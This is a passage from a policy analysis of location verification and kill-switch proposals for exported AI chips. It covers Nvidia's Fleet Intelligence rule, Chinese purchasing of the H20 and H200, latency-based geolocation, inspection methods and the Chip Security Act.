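TPM 2.0 is now in nearly all new PCs, but this is weak evidence that buyers want it. In 2021, Microsoft made it a requirement for running Windows 11, and most people who buy a PC want Windows.

### The H20 and China's later purchases

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy US export rules at the time. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues. The regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had claimed Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

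The regulator's statement also mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions on exported chips. At the time, the Chip Security Act was a bill less than three months old and had imposed no requirements. This supports part of Flynn's argument, since a foreign government was able to use the proposal alone to support an accusation.

The regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the claim in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." and announced no change to the chip. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, before the US block took full effect. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had never arrived because of geopolitics and Chinese competition.

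Beijing's other decisions suggest that industrial policy, more than fear of a kill switch, was the main cause of this response. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had concluded that domestic processors were now as good as the ones Nvidia could legally sell there. Later that year, Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers to support domestic suppliers, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Because that ban covered every foreign maker, suspicion of Nvidia's chips would not explain it.

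H200 purchases are a better test. The H200 is from the same generation as the H20 and is far more powerful, so a regulator who believed the allegation had just as much reason to fear the H200. In late 2025, the US government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. By May 2026, the government had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee records cited in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026).

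Beijing let in only a fraction of the Nvidia H200 chips meant for Chinese buyers. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The same article cites an earlier report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference (running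 finished models).

Fear of hidden functions is hard to reconcile with such a quota. If officials thought the H200 could leak data or stop on command, 10,000 of them at each of several leading internet companies would already be a serious exposure. Steering inference to Chinese chips does, however, guarantee those chips a market. The split between training and inference could also have a security reason, since a shutdown of inference would immediately damage services with millions of users, while an interrupted training run can usually resume from a saved copy.

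AsiaOne attributes Beijing's reluctance to concern about depending on US technology. This is also a security concern, but chip design cannot remove it. Even if the chips have no kill switch, Washington can stop future shipments by changing a rule, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

Chinese companies, meanwhile, have kept ordering. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. In late October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for servers with restricted Blackwell chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 figure is a quote, not a confirmed sale, but it also found an October university procurement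 notice that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each.

Scarcity explains much of the rise in price, but sellers could not expect such prices if fear of tracking had deterred most customers. Buyers of smuggled Blackwell servers have more to lose from a location check or a remote shutdown than anyone else, yet the trade continues fifteen months after their own government warned them about both. They may not believe the warning, or they may expect to keep the servers offline.

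### Nvidia's rule for neoclouds

In December 2025, four months after denying that its chips contained tracking or shutdown functions, Nvidia began offering customers Fleet Intelligence. By early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg. Nvidia's rule for all non-US neoclouds followed on November 30. Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider compliance program as a departure from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

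Nvidia did not say when neoclouds must comply with the rule, which chips it covers or what will happen to an operator that declines, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The tool covers 100,000 or more chips, but Nvidia has not said how many it has in service worldwide, so the share covered is unknown. The outlet also reports Nvidia's statement that attestation works only on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so a neocloud with older chips may have little to install for now.

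As of December 4, 2026, there is no documented case of a neocloud refusing Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool or changing suppliers because of it. The one direct reaction on record comes from a seller, Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use the tool helped win approval for sales in Malaysia, "by all means, we're going to do it."

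Rudometkin's complaints were about a new US rule that requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Rudometkin said the rule added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks, and risked "vilifying an entire region." This response is consistent with Burga's plan for conditional export controls, since the seller is willing to accept the software in exchange for access. But Rudometkin works for an American reseller that earns money when the chips arrive, and the Malaysian customers who would have to run the software may feel differently.

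Other demands from Nvidia have met more resistance. In early November, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one response: "It will definitely hurt business." Neoclouds lose paying customers under that cap, whereas they can use Fleet Intelligence for free without losing any.

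The quiet reception may also reflect how little choice neoclouds have. Faisal (2026) writes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so the company's allocation decisions determine which neoclouds grow. An operator that objects to the software could have to wait longer for chips.

Many neoclouds also depend on Nvidia for money. By July 2026, the company had committed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other support for data centers used by neoclouds and other large customers, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default. It had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers. *Nvidia has put $170bn on the line for neoclouds* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from an analysis by The Information, a technology news site. A neocloud whose lease Nvidia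 guarantees will hesitate to buy from a competitor. Its silence about the software is therefore little evidence that it trusts the software, because it cannot easily leave.

### What buyers could switch to

The easiest alternative to an Nvidia chip is another American one. AMD sells data center GPUs, and Google rents out its own AI processors. Nvidia's rule binds only Nvidia's customers, so a neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can switch to AMD. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for AMD's exports too, so buyers who wanted to avoid one would have to turn to suppliers outside the United States. A company that moves from Nvidia to AMD does not weaken American export controls, provided that AMD's chips carry an equally good check.

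Huawei is the main non-US option. Its leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, came fairly close to the H200 in raw computing speed but fell well short of Blackwell. The table gives approximate figures for single chips. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, which often limits how fast it can run a large model.

| Chip | 16-bit calculations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
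|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8.0 |

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system but drew about 3.9 times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per calculation. A buyer with cheap power might accept this, but one in Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce, probably would not. Huawei planned a newer generation, the Ascend 950, for 2026, so the gap with Nvidia's chips keeps changing.

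Software also makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has been available since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has far fewer users abroad. Switching is especially hard for a neocloud, which rents chips to other companies and needs customers willing to adapt their programs. AsiaOne cites Nvidia's software as one reason Chinese buyers still prefer the H200 for training.

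Supply may be the tightest limit. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Output has presumably grown since, but Chinese companies still want the H200, which suggests that domestic chips do not yet meet demand. Beijing is also pressing those companies to use more Chinese processors, so a cloud company in Jakarta that wanted 10,000 Ascend chips would have to compete with Alibaba for the few left to export.

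The US government has also made switching to Huawei chips legally risky. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or produce them. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Huawei processors and withdrew the statement a day later. Such pressure makes Huawei's chips less attractive and keeps some buyers with American suppliers, but it may also make those buyers more suspicious of American control.

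Buyers who want neither American nor Chinese chips have few choices. South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI processors, but mainly for inference, and neither is close to Nvidia's scale. At the end of 2026, customers outside China have no ready substitute for American chips for training large models. But a buyer planning a data center for 2029 may already be considering suppliers that could not serve it today.

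### Isolating the effect of a feature

No published survey or sales series isolates the effect of a security feature on demand for AI chips. The existing figures all mix in other factors: Intel's 1999 revenue also reflects a computer boom, and H20 sales also reflect official pressure in China. Two other American cases don't isolate the effect either. The Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device to which US agencies would hold spare keys, sold poorly, but buyers had little reason to want it. Satellite makers lost foreign customers after Washington tightened export rules in 1999, but those rules concerned licensing and added no feature to the satellites.

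Within one month, non-US operators faced Nvidia's neocloud rule, the cap on Chinese business, the new US licensing rule and a reported demand for lists of their customers, so if orders from Malaysia drop in 2027, nobody will be able to attribute the drop to Fleet Intelligence with any confidence. Lost customers will not show up in total sales either while demand exceeds supply, because others will buy the chips they would have bought.

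Comparing European and American neoclouds would be more informative. European neoclouds with few Chinese customers must run the tool, but the cap hardly affects them and their countries are not among the five in the licensing rule. American neoclouds of similar size don't have to run it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two groups' orders for Nvidia chips had been growing at the same rate, and that in 2027 the American group's orders grow by 40% and the European group's by 30%. The ten-percentage-point difference would be a rough upper estimate of the tool's effect, provided that nothing else had slowed the Europeans, such as expensive electricity or a new European policy favoring local suppliers.

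Even that comparison would measure the reaction to a vendor's rule, not to a federal mandate, which Flynn considers more damaging. It would also miss companies that chose another supplier before ordering anything from Nvidia.

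## What a latency check can show about a chip's location

Because signals travel at a limited speed, a chip that replies quickly to a landmark server must be nearby. A slow reply shows almost nothing about where the chip is, so the check works best as a way for honest owners to prove where their chips are. Nobody can yet measure how many buyers a location check would drive away.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined this kind of check in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. According to IAPS, confirming that a chip is not in a forbidden country is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world, which still involves unsolved problems. Export enforcement mostly needs the easier check, which IAPS thought was probably worth building into chips as soon as possible.

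### How the protocol works

An unsigned implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS paper and describes the exchange step by step. The owner first opens the data center's firewall to the landmark servers, because firewalls normally block such messages. The chip then connects to one landmark over an encrypted link and proves its identity with a certificate from its maker. That landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the chip's declared location. Each landmark sends the chip a previously unused random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock.

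The signature shows that the reply came from this chip. Because the number is new each time, an owner cannot record a reply in Singapore and play it back later from somewhere else. The landmark times the reply because an owner could alter a time that the chip reported.

Most GPUs cannot run this exchange by themselves, so the server's central processor (CPU) relays the messages. The CPU must not be able to sign replies itself, because the check would then locate the CPU rather than the GPU.

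A latency check requires the chip owner's cooperation. IAPS describes it as a way for owners to make a verifiable claim about a chip's location, rather than monitoring that a regulator could impose unilaterally, which may reassure some buyers. But a smuggler can refuse to take part, so the rules have to treat a failure to respond as a warning sign.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light in glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half of the round trip counts toward the distance. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometers is

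*r* = ½ × *t* × 200 = 100 × *t*

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most about 100 km to how far away the chip can be. The chip is usually closer than this limit, because cables take detours, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign. These delays loosen the limit but don't invalidate it.

If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 km of that landmark. This rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would need about 20 milliseconds. The chip may still be outside Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur is only a little over 300 km away. More landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that city, which rules out Singapore.

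Now suppose a chip's reply reaches the Singapore landmark after 25 milliseconds. The chip could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes both Hainan and Singapore itself. A chip across the street from the landmark could take that long if the network were congested or sent its traffic through another country. The owner could also add delay on purpose, though nobody can make a signal arrive sooner than its travel time allows. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. No reading can show that a chip is in China. The check can show only that a diverted chip has failed to prove it is near its declared site.

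Chips that are where their owners say they are will sometimes fail the check too. To reduce these failures, each landmark in the implementation plan sends about 20 pings in a row and uses the fastest reply, since congestion can slow a reply but never speed it up. If congestion spoiled 80% of pings at random, all 20 would fail only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). But a long detour in the cable route would slow every ping, so the owner would need a better connection or a closer landmark.

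Even a low failure rate among legitimate chips can make most alarms false when few chips have been diverted. In this invented example, a system monitors 250,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1%, or 2,500, and every diverted chip fails the check. If 2% of the legitimate chips also fail on a given day, they produce 4,950 false alarms, and only one alarm in three is genuine. The plan would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. If this cut the failure rate among legitimate chips to 0.1%, there would be about 250 false alarms, and nine alarms in ten would be genuine. The number of false alarms determines how often buyers have to explain themselves to BIS, which is part of *C*, the cost of compliance.

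The physical limit often gives a circle much larger than necessary, so researchers also estimate distance from past measurements. In the plan, landmarks ping one another across known distances and draw a curve that about 95% of the results fall below. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses each landmark's past measurements to work out how likely every location is, then picks the location with the highest combined likelihood. Both methods give a smaller area but can put a chip on the wrong side of a border even when its owner has reported its location truthfully. The estimates are acceptable for choosing which chips to investigate, but a regulator should not punish anyone based on them.

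### A data center near the Chinese border

The Singapore example is easy because China is far away. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there can show that a chip is in Vietnam only if the reply arrives in under 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. With a 2-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 200 km away, which is far enough to be about 60 km inside China. That reply would still rule out Nanning, the nearest large Chinese city, which is roughly 320 km away.

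The circle extends 100 km beyond the chip for each extra millisecond the round trip takes compared with a straight run of fiber. An extra half millisecond adds 50 km to the radius, whether the landmark is 10 km or 500 km away. Nearby landmarks are better mainly because short routes tend to have fewer routers and detours. For a data center 20 km from the border, the extra delay would have to stay below 0.2 milliseconds, which is hard to achieve on an ordinary internet connection.

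The implementation plan therefore calls for especially dense landmarks near restricted countries, including between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. It also suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals at sites close to a border. The owner would have to install antennas, which makes the check more intrusive for buyers there. At a handful of border sites, sending an inspector may be simpler.

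### Accuracy in tests

CSET says a ping-based check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. That distance corresponds to about 0.3 milliseconds of extra delay. CAIS Action Fund's figure of 50 miles (80 km) corresponds to 0.8 milliseconds. Both figures are plausible where a landmark is in or near the same city as the chip. IAPS gives a range of 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network.

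The implementation plan cites a European test that used 80 landmarks and had a median error of less than 100 km, and a US test that used 450 landmarks and had similar precision. A median gives little information about the largest errors, which are the ones likely to cause disputes. Europe and the United States also have dense networks, so the results may not apply to Southeast Asia, where lawmakers most want the check.

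Alpay and Alpay show how much the landmarks matter. They rented GPUs and tried to confirm the providers' declared locations. For a machine declared to be in Sofia, they timed signals from the machine to 30 landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, too wide to rule out Reykjavik. They then reversed the direction, timing signals to a rented B200, a Blackwell chip, from devices around the world in RIPE Atlas, a public network of more than 14,000 probes that *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) describes. These measurements put the B200 within 44 km of its declared data center, and the closest probe alone limited the distance to 79 km.

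An older chip, the V100, was farther from any useful probe, and the same method could only place it to within 270 km. In both cases the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. But most of the false locations they list for the Sofia test are on other continents, and Sydney is much easier to rule out than a city across the nearest border.

One of the 169 probes in the B200 test reported a reply in under a millisecond even though its registered location was far away. That location was evidently wrong, and the researchers discarded the probe because its result conflicted with all the others. RIPE Atlas relies on locations that hosts declare or software estimates, so an official system would need landmarks with confirmed positions.

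The owners in these tests were not trying to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count the H100 prototype as a success but call it "rudimentary." Nobody has yet measured *f*, the chance that a latency check flags a diverted chip.

### Costs and compatible chips

Avellar and Grunewald use the same cost estimates as CSIS, which put the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server at both ends of the range. In 2024, IAPS expected the whole scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At $25,000 a year each, that would pay for only 13 landmarks over three years and leave almost nothing for firmware. The newer figures are the better guide for a worldwide requirement because accuracy depends so heavily on having landmarks close by. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls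 the cost "feasible but non-trivial."

The check also needs a chip that can sign its replies. Intel (2026) lists two Nvidia chips that its attestation service supports, the H100 (Hopper generation) and the B200 (Blackwell generation). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool excludes Hopper. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that Blackwell has stronger attestation than Hopper or the older Ampere generation, and that Nvidia has been exploring options for older hardware. The H100 evidently has what a basic latency check requires, so its exclusion looks more like a choice about security and support than a physical barrier. If the exclusion continues, the check will miss many American chips that are already abroad.

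### How the check can fail

The limit of 100 km per millisecond assumes that signals travel through fiber. Signals travel about 50% faster through air or space, so a limit that holds for any connection would be 150 km per millisecond. The chip that answered Singapore in 4 milliseconds would then be within 600 km, still far from China. But a chip would have to answer the Hanoi landmark within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that it was outside China. Fast private links are a bigger threat to estimates based on ordinary internet traffic, because they can make a chip look closer than it is. IAPS expects that only moderately or highly capable adversaries could exploit this, but a state that wanted a large cluster of chips would be one of them.

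Someone who controlled a landmark could also falsify its measurements. Some methods still give the right answer when a minority of landmarks are compromised, but they need more landmarks.

The check also has gaps that don't involve cheating. A chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the check would miss diversion during shipping. A chip that never goes online also cannot respond. With a central register of chips and their declared locations, officials would know which chips should be responding and could investigate those that aren't.

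As O'Grady pointed out, a chip's location does not show who is using it. A check accurate to 20 miles also cannot reliably distinguish between data centers in the same city, so a chip could change hands locally without affecting its readings.

The signature is reliable only if the key inside the chip stays secret. Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip (Tee and Happel, 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*). If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

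Tee and Happel propose instead to identify chips by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their test program makes the parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order of the updates varies from chip to chip. Before a sale, someone would record each chip's results for many random starting numbers. After the sale, a landmark would send one of those numbers, use it only once, and compare the answer with the record.

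The researchers tried this on 24 H200s, with two starting numbers and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. This doesn't show that the method can tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, and the researchers have yet to establish that the results stay stable after shipping, restarts or large changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay found that a similar timing pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use, which is encouraging, but six hours is only a small part of a chip's life.

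Another difficulty is that each run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would shift by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to China. The running time would have to be extremely regular before the program's result could replace a signature in the timed reply. Each run would also occupy the GPU for a few seconds, so the owner would notice it more than a ping.

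### Pings against physical inspections

CSET judged methods for locating a chip by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It sorted them into physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. Tavenner reports Feldgoise as saying that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

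A location check needs to be hard to fake as well as accurate. GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 meters, but IAPS says that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. GPS also works poorly inside data centers. A latency check is far less precise, but faking its result takes much more effort.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is a strong result, but the scenarios rest on assumptions and can't supply the missing evidence on how often smugglers would defeat the check.

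IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. It puts the cost at $2.5 million a year, the same as the cheapest landmark network. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if inspectors have to fly in. The estimate also assumes more frequent visits to sites with more chips. Smugglers who order through small shell companies would get fewer visits, so their chips would be harder to find than a random chip.

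Pings become cheaper relative to inspections as sales grow, because a landmark network costs about the same however many chips it checks. If inspection costs rose in proportion to the number of chips, inspecting 5 million chips would cost $12.5 million a year, as much as the most expensive landmark network in CSIS's range. A landmark network can also check the chips every day.

CSET recommends using pings to find leads and a small number of physical inspections to follow them up. Companies would choose their own method during a testing period, after which BIS could require whichever methods had worked or keep the choice open. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when a chip is somewhere else, even after several resales. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this.

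CSET is more cautious about location verification than most supporters of the Chip Security Act. It concludes that verification would help enforcement, but that its shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate latency checks as highly effective, though they count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when determined smugglers can still get around it.

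### What each method asks of the buyer

Avellar and Grunewald also rate how much access each method requires. The table gives their ratings and summarizes what the buyer would have to accept.

| Method | What the buyer has to accept | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Requests for shipping and receiving records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors among the servers | High | Invasive |
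| Remote video inspection | Fixed cameras in the server rooms | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only for setup |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff who film whatever the auditor asks to see | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Sending chosen chips to US officials at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Latency check | New firmware and an opening in the firewall | High | Not invasive |

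At the start of an on-site inspection, the buyer hands over its export license, a list of serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, and its shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors then check a random sample of the chips, confirm that the equipment works, look for altered labels and take photographs. Much of this information would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service, so the buyer has some reason to worry about leaks.

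Visits are not foolproof either. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who shows them around.

Inspecting by video saves travel, but video is easier to stage than an in-person visit, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. With fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald would encrypt the streams and place each camera in view of another, which would record any tampering. In a video walkthrough, an auditor could ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses sealed cameras to watch nuclear material. Operators of nuclear sites expect permanent cameras, but a cloud company's customers may object to having them in the server room.

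In a random return request, a less familiar check, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. If a company declared 1,000 chips and secretly diverted 100, a request for 20 random chips would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the missing ones (1 − 0.9²⁰).

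Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the swaps data centers already make. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, or four to five in a fleet of 1,000. Twenty requests a year would be more than four times that number. If BIS kept requests to a tenth of normal replacements, the same company would get about one every two years, and the chance of catching it in any one year would be less than 5%. For an owner of this size, requests frequent enough to be a strong test would be more than a minor nuisance.

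Mail-in inspections are also the clearest case where the two assessments conflict, because CSET found that they fell short on security. An owner could send a replica or put the right serial number on the wrong chip, and embassy staff would have to notice. Avellar and Grunewald recognize this problem and propose training staff to look for it. Buyers may also object, since a company that suspects hidden functions in American chips would be reluctant to hand one to an American embassy and then plug it back in.

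The intrusiveness ratings measure access to the buyer's premises and equipment, which is only one of the reasons buyers leave. A latency check scores well because nobody enters the building, but it is the only method in the table that puts new code on the chip, which is why buyers fear remote disablement. An inspection raises *L* and *C* by exposing the site and taking up staff time. It adds nothing to the chip, so it leaves *D*, the expected loss from a shutdown, unchanged. A cloud company that distrusts American firmware might reasonably prefer two inspections a year to a daily latency check, and Huizenga's June amendment would let its supplier meet the requirement that way.

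## Leaving out remote disablement and limiting the data sent

A buyer who agrees to a latency check lets new code onto the chip and will want to know what else that code can do. A chip security mechanism can report the chip's location, report what the chip is doing, slow it down, or stop it. Detecting diversion requires only the location report. The bill's sponsors first asked Commerce to consider all four functions but have since narrowed their request to little more than location.

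### Which proposals asked for which powers

Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, originally planned to give Commerce six months to write two sets of rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The milder set would require tracking to confirm that chips were where their export licenses allowed. The harsher set would prevent chips from booting, or starting up, if they were not properly licensed. Reuters noted that a boot lock would be harder to build than a location check.

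A boot lock is also harder for an owner to block than an ordinary off switch. An off switch needs a command, which an owner can block by disconnecting the chip. A boot lock can prevent a chip from starting until it receives permission, so the vendor can stop the chip by withholding permission, and a firewall gives no protection. The offline licensing that RAND described has the same property, because the chip runs out of permitted processing unless someone renews the license. A broken license server could stop an honest customer's chips as easily as a trade dispute could.

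The Chip Security Act followed within days. As Huizenga introduced it, the bill required location verification and ordered a study of the other powers, including "workload verification methods" and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would have to require any further mechanism it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took modification to mean either slowing a chip or disabling it. The bill's wording supports that reading, since one aim of the study was to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use.

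Huizenga's June 2026 amendment is milder. The later study now focuses on detecting diversion, and the amendment does not mention workload verification or modifying smuggled chips. Commerce may impose the study's recommendations but does not have to. The table compares these plans with others from earlier sections.

| Proposal or product | Report location | Report use | Slow the chip | Stop the chip |
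|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's plan, May 2025 | Required | Not included | Not included | Required for unlicensed chips |
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Required | For study | For study | For study |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 | Required, but audits can replace it | Not named | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Burga's "High Security" certificate | One way to qualify | Not included | Another way to qualify | Not required |
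| FlexHEG | Depends on the agreed rules | Proves compliance with the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Yes | No, according to Nvidia | No, according to Nvidia |

### The clause on kill switches

A draft that Huizenga circulated in July 2025 added a clause on kill switches, which neither chamber's original bill contained. It says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause says the same about mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine," which leaves room for a small loss of security.

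The clause also appears to have been in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, based on a summary from the day before the vote. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wrote that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect functionality. This overstates the clause, which does not stop Commerce from choosing a mechanism that affects functionality.

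Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether the clause is in the final defense bill until the text is published, but Faisal's summary of the deal mentions no power to slow or stop chips. A buyer should then read the clause and look in particular for the verb "direct."

A later rule might still add such powers. Under the June text, Commerce would repeat its study of stronger mechanisms every year for three years after the first one. If the Act becomes law this month and each study opens a new two-year window for imposing them, the last window would close in December 2033. A company could keep the chips it had already installed, but if it planned to expand its data center in 2030, it could not know today what the new chips would have to contain.

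A government lawyer could argue that a clause about what the Act directs does not restrict what it permits. An opponent would answer that the study is meant to improve detection, which a kill switch does not do. The opponent might have trouble getting a court to hear that argument, because the amendment would apply a section of export control law that exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies.

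Congress could write a firmer, one-sentence clause forbidding Commerce from requiring remote disablement under this or any other law. But Congress could later repeal that clause, and Foster already intends to propose operating licenses next year, according to Newsroom America.

### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Nvidia stated its position in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, days after China's internet regulator questioned the company about the H20. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that attackers could find a hidden control, and that the same weakness would exist in every chip of that model, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. As a historical example, he cited the Clipper chip, in which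 researchers found serious flaws.

Reber made an exception for optional functions that the owner controls, such as those for finding or wiping a lost phone. CAIS Action Fund quotes Reber's words, "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors," and argues that a latency check is such a feature. It also rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip, because a latency check needs no new hardware, cannot read the owner's data and has no secret parts. Those differences are real, but Reber was defending features that a user could decline, and an owner would not be free to decline a check required by law. Non-US neoclouds are already in a similar position with Fleet Intelligence.

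Nvidia's experience with a milder control supports Reber's point about attackers. In 2021 the company began selling gaming cards that detected when they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut their mining speed by about half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model. In 2022 a mining company published software that defeated the limiter on other cards. Hackers who broke into Nvidia that February demanded that it remove the limiter and leaked certificates that criminals then used to sign malware. A function that could stop an AI data center would attract much more capable attackers than a limiter meant to keep cards in stock for gamers.

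The episode also shows that Nvidia knows how to make a chip run slower on a particular kind of work. Its AI customers don't face such a limit because the company has chosen not to impose one.

### Firmware updates as a latent kill switch

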